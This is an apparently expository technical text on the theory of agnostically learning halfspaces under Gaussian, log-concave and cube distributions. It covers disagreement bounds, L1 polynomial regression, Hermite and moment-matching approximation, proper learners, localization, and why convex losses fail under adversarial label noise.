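For isotropic log-concave inputs, the probability lies between two constant multiples of θ. Balcan and Long prove the lower bound by keeping only the part of the wedges within 1/9 of the origin. This part has area θ/81, and the density there is at least a positive constant. The upper bound holds because the density in the plane decays exponentially with distance from the origin, so even an infinitely long wedge has probability at most a constant times its angle. For example, if the inputs are uniform over the square with corners (±√3, ±√3), the probability is always between θ/4 and θ/2, and it is larger when the wedges point towards the corners.

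The wedge picture and the tail bound together imply that most disagreements lie near the boundary of v. A point in a wedge that is farther than b from this boundary must be at least b/θ from the origin, and few inputs are that far out. For Gaussian inputs with θ = 0.1 and b = 0.3, only 1.1% of the inputs in a wedge are more than 3 from the origin in this plane. At least 98.9% of the disagreements therefore lie in the band of half-width 0.3 around the boundary, which contains 24% of all inputs. For log-concave inputs, Balcan and Long prove that the share of disagreements outside the band can be made as small as desired by making the half-width a large enough multiple of θ. Localization relies on this to ignore everything outside the band.

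Rotational symmetry, unlike log-concavity, also ensures that without noise the averaging rule's expected vector points exactly along w, because every reflection that fixes w leaves the joint distribution of inputs and labels unchanged. The uniform distribution on the square is log-concave but not rotationally symmetric, and there the expected vector can point in a different direction. If the target is at 0.3 radians to the horizontal axis, the expected vector is at only 0.21, and the resulting halfspace has 2.4% error even with unlimited clean data.

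Known guarantees show a similar gap between uniform and log-concave inputs. Shen (2021), in *On the Power of Localized Perceptron for Label-Optimal Learning of Halfspaces*, reports that averaging tolerates adversarial label noise at a rate of about ε for uniform inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For log-concave inputs, an averaging-based method tolerates only about ε³, even after boosting, which combines many weak classifiers.

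### Variance inside a band

Suppose a learner has current weight vector u and uses only the examples x in the band |u·x| ≤ b. It considers new weight vectors a within distance r of u. A corrupted label can do the most harm where |a·x| is large, so the analysis requires the mean of (a·x)² inside the band to be small.

For Gaussian inputs, we can bound the mean by splitting a into a multiple of u and a vector a′ that is perpendicular to u and has length at most r. Inside the band, the multiple of u contributes at most b². Because a′·x is independent of u·x, restricting the inputs to the band does not change the distribution of a′·x, and a′ contributes at most r². The mean is therefore at most b² + r², which is 0.02 when b = r = 0.1, compared with 1 for the same direction over all inputs.

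Log-concave inputs are harder because a′·x and u·x may be dependent even though they are uncorrelated, so inputs in the band could be unusually spread out in the direction of a′. Awasthi and colleagues limit this spread using the exponential decay of the density in the plane. The probability that an input lies in the band and has |a′·x| above a threshold is at most a constant times b times a factor that shrinks exponentially as the threshold grows. The band has probability at least a constant times b, so b cancels when the first probability is divided by the second, and a′·x has exponential tails inside the band. They conclude that the mean of (a·x)² in the band is at most a constant times (b² + r²). An earlier version of their paper had a weaker bound for log-concave inputs, and its tolerable noise rate was lower by a logarithmic factor.

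### Approximating the sign by a polynomial

Polynomial regression, the method for reaching opt + ε, relies on a different property: some polynomial of fairly low degree is close to the halfspace on average. Since a halfspace depends only on z = w·x, it is enough to find a polynomial p(z) in one variable. Then p(w·x) is a polynomial of the same degree in the d coordinates.

No polynomial is close to the sign function on the whole line, because a polynomial cannot jump at zero and, unless it is constant, it grows without limit. The average error over the inputs can still be small, because anti-concentration means that few inputs lie near the jump, and light tails mean that few lie where the polynomial is huge. The same reasoning applies when the jump is at a threshold t.

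For Gaussian inputs, one can calculate the smallest possible mean squared error for a jump at zero exactly:

| Degree | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 99 | about 5% |
| 2,600 | about 1% |

The mean squared error shrinks like one over the square root of the degree, so reaching an error of ε² requires a degree of order 1/ε⁴. This matches the running time d^(O(1/ε⁴)) that Shen quotes for polynomial regression with uniform inputs. For log-concave inputs, Kalai and colleagues showed that the necessary degree still depends only on ε, not on d, because exponential tails shrink faster than any fixed polynomial grows.

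### Conditions weaker than log-concavity

Most of these proofs never use log-concavity beyond a few bounds on projections, so researchers have turned those bounds into assumptions of their own. Papers often call such distributions "well-behaved". Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions*, assume that the inputs are isotropic and that every two-dimensional projection meets three conditions:

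- the density is at least 1/U within distance R of the origin;
- the density is at most U everywhere;
- the probability of being farther than t(ε) from the origin is at most ε.

The first condition is called anti-anti-concentration. The conditions imply that two halfspaces at angle θ disagree with probability at least (R²/U)·θ and at most U·t(ε)²·θ + ε. Isotropic log-concave distributions satisfy the conditions with U = e·2¹⁷ ≈ 356,000, R = 1/9 and t(ε) of order log(1/ε).

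These constants are very loose. They guarantee a disagreement of only about θ/29,000,000, whereas the actual disagreement on the square is at least θ/4. The same paper's bound on the number of steps also depends on them, through the factor U¹²/R¹⁸, which is about 10⁸⁴ for these values. The algorithm is ordinary gradient descent and may need far fewer steps, but we cannot estimate how many from the theorem.

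The conditions also cover some distributions with heavier tails. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that they hold for s-concave distributions, which extend the log-concave family, when s is at least −1/(2d+3). For these, the bound on the probability beyond distance T in a plane falls only as 1/T⁶.

Balcan and Long also extend their results to nearly log-concave densities, which satisfy the log-concavity inequality up to a small constant factor. Such a density can have several peaks, as does an equal mixture of two Gaussians whose means are slightly too far apart for the mixture to be log-concave.

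Other proofs need density bounds on projections onto more than two dimensions. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) allows label noise whose flip probability can approach 1/2, and assumes a lower bound on the density of three-dimensional projections. Its algorithm restricts the inputs to a band and then divides each one by its coordinate along the current weight vector. This removes one dimension, so the proof needs bounds on three-dimensional projections of the original inputs to get bounds on two-dimensional projections of the transformed ones.

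### Which distributions have which properties

On the cube, the angle between two weight vectors is not a reliable guide to how often their classifiers disagree. The signs of x₁ and x₁ + 0.9x₂ agree at every point, although the weight vectors are 42 degrees apart. The signs of x₁ − x₂ + 0.01x₃ and x₁ − x₂ − 0.01x₃ differ at half of the points, although the angle is less than one degree. The fraction of points in a slab also depends heavily on the slab's direction. The slab around x₁ = x₂ contains half of the points however thin it is, while the one around x₁ = 0 is empty if its half-width b is below 1. When the weights are spread evenly over many coordinates, w·x is close to normal, and slabs that are not too thin have about the same probability as under a Gaussian.

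The cube does have light tails, and low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces on it. The proof uses the fact that a halfspace's label usually stays the same when a few randomly chosen coordinates change sign. It doesn't need anti-concentration in the given direction, so polynomial regression also works on the cube.

In the table, the sphere has radius √d with d at least 4, C is a constant that may differ between entries, and p is the probability of the band.

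| Property | Gaussian | Sphere | Isotropic log-concave | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement at angle θ | θ/π | θ/π | between θ/C and Cθ | no such relation |
| Probability of a thin slab around the origin | about 0.8b | about 0.8b for large d | between b/8 and 2b | anything from 0 to 1/2 |
| Probability that \|w·x\| > t | at most 2e^(−t²/2) | at most 2e^(−t²/2) | at most e^(1−t) | at most 2e^(−t²/2) |
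| Density of plane projections near the origin | about 0.16 | about 0.16 for large d | at least 1/C | no density |
| Mean of (a·x)² in a band | at most b² + r² | at most (4/3)(b² + r²) | at most C(b² + r²) | extra factor of order log(1/p), and the band may be empty |
| Low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces | yes | yes | yes, but the degree may be higher | yes |

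## Coming within ε of the best halfspace: polynomial regression

If some polynomial of degree k is close to the best halfspace on average over the inputs, a learner can reach error opt + ε by fitting a polynomial to the labels. Kalai and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm, L1 polynomial regression:

1. *Expand.* Replace each input with the values of all its monomials up to degree k.
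2. *Fit.* Find the polynomial p of degree at most k with the smallest average absolute error, which is the mean of |p(xⱼ) − yⱼ| over the sample.
3. *Threshold.* Choose the t between −1 and 1 for which the sign of p(x) − t makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, and output that classifier.

The expansion is the same lift that the hardness proofs use. The fit is a linear program that minimizes the sum of extra variables eⱼ, one per example, subject to −eⱼ ≤ p(xⱼ) − yⱼ ≤ eⱼ. For the last step, sorting the values p(xⱼ) is enough, because all thresholds between two neighbouring values give the same labels. The learner is improper because it outputs a polynomial threshold function. It handles affine halfspaces as easily as homogeneous ones, and it does not need isotropic inputs, because a linear change of coordinates preserves a polynomial's degree.

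### The proof

Let c be the best halfspace, and suppose that some degree-k polynomial p* has mean absolute error E|c(x) − p*(x)| at most ε over the marginal distribution of x.

A polynomial with a small absolute error yields a classifier with few mistakes. Suppose the threshold t is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. If an example has label +1 and p(x) = 0.4, the classifier mislabels it only when t lands between 0.4 and 1, which has probability 0.3, half the absolute error of 0.6. For every example, the probability of a mistake is at most |p(x) − y|/2. The expected fraction of the sample that a random threshold mislabels is therefore at most half the mean absolute error, and the best threshold does at least as well.

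The fitted polynomial p has the smallest mean absolute error on the sample, so p* cannot beat it there:

mean |p − y| ≤ mean |p* − y| ≤ mean |c − y| + mean |p* − c|.

The difference c − y is 0 where the halfspace is correct and ±2 where it is wrong, so the expected value of the right-hand side is at most 2·opt + ε. The classifier's expected error on the sample is at most half of this, or opt + ε/2.

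With a number of examples polynomial in d^k/ε, the classifier's expected error on fresh data exceeds its expected error on the sample by at most ε/4, so it is at most opt + 3ε/4. By Markov's inequality, a single run then produces a classifier with error below opt + 7ε/8 with probability at least ε/16. To reduce the failure probability to δ, the learner repeats the procedure on new data about (1/ε)·log(1/δ) times and keeps the classifier that does best on a separate test set.

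The proof uses the marginal only to show that p* exists. The labels can be arbitrary, and the algorithm doesn't need to know p* or which distribution the inputs come from. For some classes, no assumption about the marginal is needed. Kalai and colleagues show this for disjunctions such as "x₂ or x₅ is true", which are halfspaces on the cube. For every disjunction, some polynomial of degree about √d·log(1/ε) is within ε of it at every point of the cube, so the same algorithm learns disjunctions agnostically under any distribution on the cube, in time roughly 2^√d. General halfspaces have no such approximation, and the degree they need depends on the distribution of the inputs.

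### Why absolute error

Least squares takes less computation, since a single matrix inversion solves it, but it is more sensitive to flipped labels than minimising absolute error. If p(x) = 5 at some input and an adversary flips the label there from + to −, the squared error rises from 16 to 36, while the absolute error rises only from 4 to 6. In general, a flip changes the squared error by 4|p(x)|, which has no upper limit, and the absolute error by at most 2. Low-degree polynomials are largest far from the centre, so an adversary who flips labels there can greatly change a least-squares fit.

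The triangle inequality used in the proof fails for squares. Its substitute, (a − c)² ≤ 2(a − b)² + 2(b − c)², introduces a factor of 2, and each mistake of the halfspace now contributes 4, so the bound becomes 8·opt + ε. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie had earlier proved a bound of 1/4 + opt(1 − opt) + ε for least squares on the cube. At opt = 1%, the first bound is about 8% and the second about 26%, while at opt = 5% they are about 40% and 30%.

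Support vector machines with a polynomial kernel resemble the L1 algorithm but use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·p(x)), which does not penalize a polynomial for overshooting the label on the correct side. Kalai and colleagues point out that their proof still works with this loss, without regularization and with the best threshold instead of 0. The kernel trick avoids writing out the monomials, but it saves no time here because the proof needs about d^k examples anyway.

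### The sign function in Hermite polynomials

For Gaussian inputs, z = w·x is a standard normal variable. Take the threshold to be 0. The Hermite polynomials H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on, one of each degree, are orthonormal under the Gaussian: the mean of Hᵢ(z)Hⱼ(z) is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first three odd ones are

- H₁ = z
- H₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6
- H₅ = (z⁵ − 10z³ + 15z)/√120.

The sign function is a sum of multiples of Hermite polynomials. The coefficient of Hᵢ is the mean of sign(z)·Hᵢ(z), and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, the mean square of the sign function. The even-degree coefficients are zero because the sign function is odd. The squared coefficients are 2/π, or 63.7%, at degree 1, 1/(3π), or 10.6%, at degree 3, and 3/(20π), or 4.8%, at degree 5. Cutting the sum off at degree k leaves a mean squared error equal to the sum of the squared coefficients above degree k, which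 is why the errors for degrees 1, 3 and 5 were 36%, 26% and 21%.

Truncating the expansion at degree 3 gives about 1.20z − 0.13z³. This polynomial equals 1.06 at z = 1 and 1.33 at z = 2, returns to zero at z = 3, and has the wrong sign beyond that. The wrong sign matters little because only 0.3% of inputs have |z| above 3.

The weight at degree i falls like i^(−3/2), so the mean squared error shrinks like 1/√k. Kalai and colleagues then bound the mean absolute error using the fact that the mean of |Z| is at most the square root of the mean of Z². This gives a bound of a constant times k^(−1/4), so they need a degree of order 1/ε⁴.

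Taking the square root of the mean squared error gives a looser bound on the mean absolute error than necessary. Near zero, Hᵢ oscillates like a sine wave of frequency √i, so a polynomial of degree k that does not grow too large elsewhere cannot climb from −1 to +1 over a distance much shorter than 1/√k. Its error is of order 1 in a slab of about this width and much smaller outside, so its mean absolute error is of order 1/√k. The mean squared error is also of order 1/√k, because squaring a number near 1 hardly changes it, but its square root is of order k^(−1/4), which is larger. A degree of order 1/ε² is thus both sufficient and necessary to bring the mean absolute error down to ε. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, credit the sufficiency to Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson (2010) and the necessity to Ganzburg (2008).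 The algorithm never uses p*, so users could run it at this lower degree without changing anything else.

One can calculate the smallest possible mean absolute error for a homogeneous halfspace. It is close to 0.89/√(k+2) for odd k, and half of it is the excess over opt in the guarantee, before any sampling error:

| Degree | Mean absolute error | Guarantee | Monomials with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
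| 1 | 52% | opt + 26% | 101 |
| 3 | 40% | opt + 20% | 176,851 |
| 5 | 34% | opt + 17% | 97 million |
| 19 | 19% | opt + 10% | about 5 × 10²¹ |

Degree 4 already means about 4.6 million monomials, and for homogeneous halfspaces it guarantees no more than degree 3 does. The learner needs more examples than monomials, because otherwise the polynomial could usually fit any labels exactly. A table with 4.6 million rows and as many columns needs about 170 terabytes, and it is only the input to the linear program. For an excess of 10%, the computation is infeasible. The squared-error route would have required a degree of about 160.

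The guarantee can be very pessimistic when opt is small. For homogeneous halfspaces and inputs uniform on the sphere, Kalai and colleagues show that essentially the same algorithm as the degree-1 version has error of order opt·√log(1/opt) + ε. This tends to ε as opt tends to zero, whereas the degree-1 bound in the table would still allow 26% error.

### Smoothing and surface area

Pesenti and colleagues prove a bound of nearly the right order in a few lines, by smoothing the halfspace before cutting off its expansion. Fix a number ρ slightly below 1. Replace f(x) with the average of f(ρx + √(1−ρ²)·g) over a fresh Gaussian vector g. The error has two parts:

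- *Smoothing.* The mean absolute difference between f and its smoothed version is twice the probability that f labels x and its perturbed copy differently. For a homogeneous halfspace, this probability is arccos(ρ)/π, by the same formula that relates disagreement to angle.
- *Cutting.* Smoothing multiplies the coefficient at degree i by ρ^i, so dropping everything above degree k costs at most ρ^(k+1).

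With ρ = 0.9625 and k = 96, the two parts add up to 0.2, which gives opt + 10%. In general, choosing 1 − ρ of order ε² makes the first part of order ε, and choosing k of order log(1/ε)/ε² then does the same for the second. The degree here is about five times the best one, 19, but the argument applies to far more than halfspaces.

The argument requires only that a small perturbation rarely carries an input across the decision boundary. Gaussian surface area measures this risk. It is the Gaussian probability of the shell of points outside a set but within δ of it, divided by δ, in the limit as δ shrinks to zero. For a halfspace with threshold t, it equals the normal density at t, which is at most 0.4 in any dimension. The probability of crossing is at most √π·√(1−ρ) times the surface area, so a degree of about Γ²/ε², up to a logarithm, is enough for a class whose members have surface area at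 most Γ. Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio introduced this measure into learning theory in 2008, with a degree of Γ²/ε⁴. An intersection of m halfspaces has surface area of order √log m at most, so the exponent in the running time grows only with log m. Convex sets can have surface area of order d^(1/4), which puts √d into the exponent.

### The cube

The same argument works on the cube, with products of distinct coordinates replacing Hermite polynomials and redrawing each coordinate with probability 1 − ρ replacing the addition of Gaussian noise. Pesenti and colleagues adapted their proof from a cube version by Feldman, Kothari and Vondrák. Redrawing changes a halfspace's label with probability at most a constant times √(1−ρ), so a degree of order log(1/ε)/ε² is again enough, compared with 1/ε⁴ in the 2006 theorem.

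The older exponent still appears in recent work. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that answer + when at least r of m halfspaces do. The exponent in its agnostic learning time is proportional to 1/ε⁴ on the cube, which is what the squared-error route gives, and, up to logarithms, to 1/ε² for Gaussian inputs. Getting the exponent much below 1/ε² on the cube looks difficult, because Kalai and colleagues show that such an algorithm would also be the fastest known for learning parities from noisy labels. For Gaussian inputs, lower bounds for statistical query algorithms match the exponent 1/ε².

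### Log-concave inputs and matching moments

For log-concave inputs, Kalai and colleagues proved that a suitable degree exists without saying how large it is. They showed that every log-concave density on the line with mean 0 and variance 1 is at most 32e ≈ 87 times one fixed density, e^(−|z|/16)/32. A polynomial that is close to the sign function under this density is therefore close under all of them, up to the same factor. Such a polynomial exists because polynomials can approximate any square-integrable function under an exponential density, but this fact doesn't give the degree needed for a given error.

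The rate is poor because the tails are heavier. Under the Gaussian, z^k times the density peaks at √k, so a polynomial of degree k has to be well behaved over a range of order √k. Its k zeros therefore allow about √k oscillations per unit of length. Under an exponential density the range is of order k, so the zeros allow only a constant number per unit on average, and the resolution near zero improves only logarithmically in k. *Learning Halfspaces Under Log-Concave Densities* (Kane, Klivans and Meka, 2013) derives a degree of 2^(O(1/ε²)) for a single halfspace from earlier work on weighted approximation. Ignoring the constant in the exponent, this is about 10³⁰ at ε = 10%. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (November 2026) still gives the complexity as d^(f(1/ε)) for an unspecified growing function f.

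| Inputs | Degree in the 2006 paper | Degree from later proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | O(1/ε⁴) | O(1/ε²) |
| Uniform on the cube | O(1/ε⁴) | O(log(1/ε)/ε²) |
| Log-concave | finite, no explicit bound | 2^(O(1/ε²)) |

Kane and colleagues' own theorems cover arbitrary functions of m halfspaces. Before their work, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for log-concave inputs, even for the intersection of two halfspaces with clean labels. One of their two proofs smooths the classifier with a kernel suited to exponential tails and uses a polynomial of degree exp(O(m⁴/ε⁴)), while the other doesn't construct a polynomial.

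In the second proof, for a single halfspace, let f be 1 on the positive side and 0 on the negative side. We want a polynomial P of degree k that is at least f everywhere but has nearly the same mean. Since P is never below f, the mean of P − f is also the mean absolute error. Now take any other distribution with the same moments as the inputs up to degree k, meaning the same averages of all monomials up to that degree. P has the same mean under both distributions, so f's mean under the other distribution cannot exceed P's mean. Conversely, by linear programming duality, the smallest possible mean of P equals the largest mean that f can have under any such distribution. A polynomial with small error therefore exists exactly when the first k moments nearly determine the probability of the halfspace.

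Two moments are far from enough. Let z equal −M with probability 1/(1+M²) and 1/M otherwise. Then z has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal variable. But it is positive with probability M²/(1+M²), which is 99% for M = 10 and approaches 1 as M grows. Since the mean of a quadratic depends only on the first two moments, no quadratic that lies above the step function has a mean below 1.

For larger k, Kane and colleagues use a classical theorem that bounds the distance between two distributions with the same first 2k moments. The bound shrinks as a sum of reciprocal moments grows. The j-th absolute moment of an isotropic log-concave variable is at most j^j, so the sum is at least of order 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or about log k, and the distance is at most of order (log k)^(−1/4). Anti-concentration turns this into a bound on how much a halfspace's probability can differ between the two distributions.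 The resulting degree is roughly exp(1/ε⁴), worse than the best bound for one halfspace, but the method needs no independence between coordinates. It also suggests a way to test an assumption about the inputs by comparing moments on the learner's own sample.

Lighter tails remove the exponential from Kane and colleagues' exponent for one halfspace. The exponent drops to about 1/(σε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs have Gaussian-type tails and carry some Gaussian measurement noise whose standard deviation is at least σ times that of the inputs in every direction. The inputs themselves need not be log-concave, because the noise supplies the anti-concentration.

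### Getting a halfspace back

A halfspace has d + 1 parameters, while the classifier from polynomial regression may have millions and is only guaranteed to do about as well. In 2021, Diakonikolas et al., in *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, gave the first proper learner for Gaussian inputs whose running time is comparable to that of polynomial regression. It uses a polynomial only to find out which directions matter. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, outline it in three steps:

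1. Fit a polynomial P of degree about 1/ε⁴ by least squares.
2. Compute the matrix M, the mean of ∇P(x)∇P(x)ᵀ over the inputs, and let V be the space spanned by its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.
3. Try a fine grid of halfspaces with weight vectors in V, and output the one that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh data.

If a halfspace with weight vector w produced all the labels, the best-fitting P would depend only on w·x. Its gradient would always be parallel to w, and M would have a single non-zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector w. With arbitrary labels, V may have more dimensions, and the best weight vector may lie partly outside it. The proof has to show that V still contains the weight vector of a halfspace that is almost as good.

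Suppose V contains only the first axis, and the best halfspace is the sign of 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. Replacing x₂ with a fixed number z gives the sign of 0.8x₁ + 0.6z, a halfspace with its weight vector in V and a shifted threshold. For z = 1, its output is + when x₁ is above −0.75. If the average of these halfspaces over a normal z loses little correlation with the labels, at least one of them also loses little.

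Suppose the average did lose a lot. The difference between the best halfspace and the average would correlate with the labels, and so would a low-degree polynomial Q close to this difference. P cannot already account for this correlation, because it hardly varies along the second axis, which lies outside V. Adding a small multiple of Q to P would improve the fit, which is impossible because P is already the best fit among polynomials of its degree.

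The 2021 algorithm takes time d^(O(1/ε⁴)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε⁶)). Tikhonov and Vasilyan reduce both terms, to d^(O(1/ε²)) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε^2.5)). They replace the squared error with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yP(x))). A label flip has only a bounded effect on the slope of this loss, so their proof can use polynomials that are close to the halfspace in absolute error, and degree 1/ε² is enough. They also add a penalty of order ε^(3/2) times the trace of M^(1/2), which discourages P from varying in many directions at once. (A second penalty, 1/128 times the mean of P², keeps the minimum well defined.)

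V has at most about ε^(−5/2) dimensions. The zero polynomial has loss log 2, so the penalty at the minimum is at most about log 2, and the trace of M^(1/2) is at most of order ε^(−3/2). Each eigenvalue of M above ε² adds at least ε to this trace, which gives the bound on V. Searching a grid in that many dimensions gives the second term of the running time. Ignoring constants, ε = 10% allows 316 dimensions, so the reduction doesn't help when the data have only 100 input variables. When ε is at least 1/log d, the first term dominates, and the proper learner is about as fast as the best improper one.

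Both steps of this argument require a Gaussian's component in one direction to be independent of the rest, so that the proof can redraw that component without changing the marginal. Log-concave inputs lack this independence. Zheng's proper learner handles log-concave inputs, but its error is a constant multiple of opt.

*Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) gives the first efficient agnostic learners for halfspaces that are differentially private, which means that changing one example barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. It gives both a proper and an improper learner for Gaussian inputs, and an improper learner for log-concave inputs.

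### Choosing which inputs to label

The learners so far have used only the examples they were given. If a learner can also choose inputs and ask for their labels, the exponent of d in its running time no longer has to grow as ε shrinks. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) quotes a 2024 theorem on proper learning of halfspaces under Gaussian inputs. The learner reaches error opt + ε using poly(d/ε) examples and queries, in time poly(d/ε) + (1/ε)^(O(1/ε⁶)).

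Queries help a learner find the relevant directions, because it can compare the labels at x and at perturbed copies of x to measure how they vary in each direction. A learner with random examples has to infer this from a polynomial with about d^k coefficients. At degree 19, raising d from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the number of coefficients by about 10¹⁸, while a query learner's running time grows only polynomially in d. The term in 1/ε is still enormous when ε is small. A query learner also needs someone to label the inputs it makes up, so it can't work from a fixed data set. If the learner must first test whether the inputs are Gaussian, the same paper's combined algorithm again needs about d^(1/ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

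## Coming within a constant factor in polynomial time: localization

Polynomial regression is slow for small ε because a single polynomial must closely approximate the best halfspace over the whole input space. A learner that accepts an error of C·opt + ε can avoid this slowdown. Even a rough classifier correctly classifies most inputs far from its boundary, so the learner can improve it in a narrow band around the boundary, then repeat with a narrower band. Awasthi and colleagues built their label-noise algorithm on this idea. Balcan and others had used it in 2007 to reduce the number of labels needed, without regard to running time.

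### The algorithm

The algorithm fits halfspaces with a rescaled hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ). The loss is at least 1 when w misclassifies x, and zero when w classifies x correctly with |w·x| ≥ τ. The scale τ has to shrink with the band. In a band of half-width 0.01, τ = 1 would give nearly every example a loss close to 1, whether or not w classified it correctly.

1. *Start.* Take a unit vector w at an acute angle to the target's weight vector. Unless a vector is exactly perpendicular to the target's, either it or its opposite qualifies, so the learner can run the algorithm from both and keep the better result.
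2. *Sample.* Draw fresh examples and keep those in the band |w·x| < b. The first round can use all inputs.
3. *Fit.* Among the vectors of length at most 1 that lie within distance r of w, find one whose average hinge loss on the sample is close to the smallest possible.
4. *Update.* Scale this vector to length 1 and make it the new w.
5. *Shrink.* Divide b, r and τ by the same constant, which is at least 2, and go back to step 2.

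The learner outputs w after a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε). Each fit is a convex problem because the hinge loss is convex in w and the allowed vectors form the intersection of two balls.

### Why each round halves the angle

In the earlier Gaussian example, w is at an angle of 0.1 to the target, and the two disagree on 3.2% of inputs. The band of half-width 0.3 contains 24% of inputs and at least 98.9% of the disagreements, so w and the target disagree outside the band on at most 0.035% of all inputs. With r = 0.1, the new vector is also within an angle of about 0.1 of w, so it too disagrees with w outside the band on at most about 0.035% of all inputs.

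To halve the angle, the learner has to reduce the disagreement to 1.6% of inputs. At most 0.07% can come from outside the band, which leaves 1.5% of all inputs, or 6.4% of the band. The old classifier's error in the band is 13%, so the fit only has to halve it. In each further round the angle, the band and r are all half as large as before, and the error that the fit has to reach in the band stays at 6.4% however small the angle becomes.

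Minimizing the hinge loss can achieve this accuracy if the labels in the band are clean enough. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error in the band is at most the average hinge loss on clean labels. This loss is small for the target, because only inputs within τ of its boundary contribute, and these are a small share of the band when τ is a small fraction of b. The target is also one of the candidate vectors, so the chosen vector's loss on the sample is not much higher than the target's.

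The sample's labels are noisy, however. Flipping the label of x changes the loss of a vector v by at most 2|v·x|/τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, all the flips together change the average loss in the band by at most

(2/τ) · √(noise rate in the band) · √(mean of (v·x)² in the band).

The mean of (v·x)² in the band is at most a constant times b² + r². Because b, r and τ shrink together, the whole expression is at most a constant times the square root of the noise rate in the band. Awasthi and colleagues point out that using the largest value in the sample instead of the mean would lower the tolerable noise rate by a factor of about √d, or 100 in 10,000 dimensions.

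### Where to stop

As the band narrows, its noise rate can rise, because the adversary may have put all its corrupted labels there. If it corrupts 0.1% of all labels and the inputs are Gaussian, the worst case is:

| Half-width b | Share of inputs in the band | Worst noise rate in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 1.25% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 0.002 | 0.16% | over 60% |

At b = 0.002 the adversary can reverse most of the labels in the band, and fitting them would make the classifier worse, so the learner has to stop earlier. Suppose the fit tolerates a noise rate of 1.25% within the band. The last useful band then has b = 0.1. If b is three times the angle, as before, the angle is 0.033 at the start of that round and 0.017 at the end, and the final classifier disagrees with the target on 0.53% of inputs, about five times the overall noise rate. With a tenth as many corrupted labels,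 the last band is a tenth as wide and the final disagreement is again about five times the overall noise rate, so the final error is proportional to opt.

If opt is unknown, the learner can run the algorithm with the noise rate set to ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, and keep the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh data.

The proof gives a far worse constant than five. With Gaussian values, the inequalities above guarantee a halving only when at most about one label in ten million in the band is wrong, and C is on the order of a million. Cauchy–Schwarz is a loose bound here, so the algorithm may do much better, but the theorem shows only that some constant exists.

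Each step of the proof relies on a particular property of the inputs:

| Step | Property |
|---|---|
| If w has a small error, the target is within r of w | Halfspaces at angle θ disagree on at least a constant times θ |
| The new classifier is almost as good as the target outside the band | Light tails, which leave few disagreements far from the boundary |
| The target has a small hinge loss in the band | Anti-concentration around the target's boundary |
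| The noise rate in the band is at most a constant times η/b | The band has probability at least a constant times b |
| Flipped labels change the average loss only a little | The variance bound inside the band |
| A small error in the band adds little to the overall error | The band has probability at most a constant times b |

Localization also reduces the number of labels needed. The learner can tell whether an input is in the band without seeing its label, so it can discard most inputs without requesting their labels. The number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), although the number of unlabelled inputs is still polynomial in 1/ε. Shen's algorithm brings both numbers close to the minimum, using about d/ε inputs and d labels, up to logarithmic factors. It replaces the hinge-loss fit with perceptron updates, samples only from the half of the band where w predicts +, and changes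 w only when the label is −.

### Why one convex loss on all the data does worse

Minimizing one convex loss over all the data, as logistic regression and linear support vector machines do, would be simpler. The simplest case is the averaging rule, which minimizes the linear loss −y(w·x) over unit vectors w. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the target is the sign of x₁, and the adversary flips the 0.1% of labels for which y·x₂ is largest (those above 3.09). The expected value of yx moves from (0.80, 0) to about (0.80, −0.0067). The resulting halfspace disagrees with the target on 0.27% of inputs, or 2.7 times the noise rate. If the adversary flips only one label in a million, the cut-off rises to 4.75 and the disagreement rises to 3.9 times the noise rate.

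The ratio of the error to opt grows as opt shrinks. An example's influence on the average is proportional to its distance from the origin, and an adversary who can corrupt only a smaller fraction of the examples can concentrate on more distant ones. For Gaussian inputs this distance is about √(2·log(1/opt)), so the error is of order opt·√log(1/opt). Kalai and colleagues' degree-1 bound for the sphere has the same form.

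*Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) proves that no other convex loss avoids the problem. The theorem covers every loss of the form ℓ(−y(w·x)) with ℓ convex and non-decreasing, including the hinge and logistic losses. The slope of such a loss is at least as steep at a misclassified example as at a correctly classified one, so a flipped label far from the origin always has a large effect. The adversary can use the same flips against every such loss, changing labels only outside a circle of radius Z in one plane. Near the target, the clean examples pull w back with a strength proportional to its angle θ from the target. The flipped examples pull it away with a strength of about opt times Z, so the two can balance only when θ is at least of order opt·Z.

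Heavier tails make this worse because the adversary can then find more distant examples. The table below omits constant factors. The bounds for convex losses are lower bounds for the worst input distribution of each type, and the last column gives an upper bound for the sigmoid loss described below.

| Inputs | Any convex loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt·√log(1/opt) | opt |
| Log-concave | opt·log(1/opt) | opt |
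| Density in every plane falls like 1/distance^(2+s), with s > 2 | opt^(1−1/s) | opt |

For Gaussian inputs, the penalty is small at any realistic noise rate. But for s = 3 and opt = 0.1%, the bound in the last row is 1%, ten times opt.

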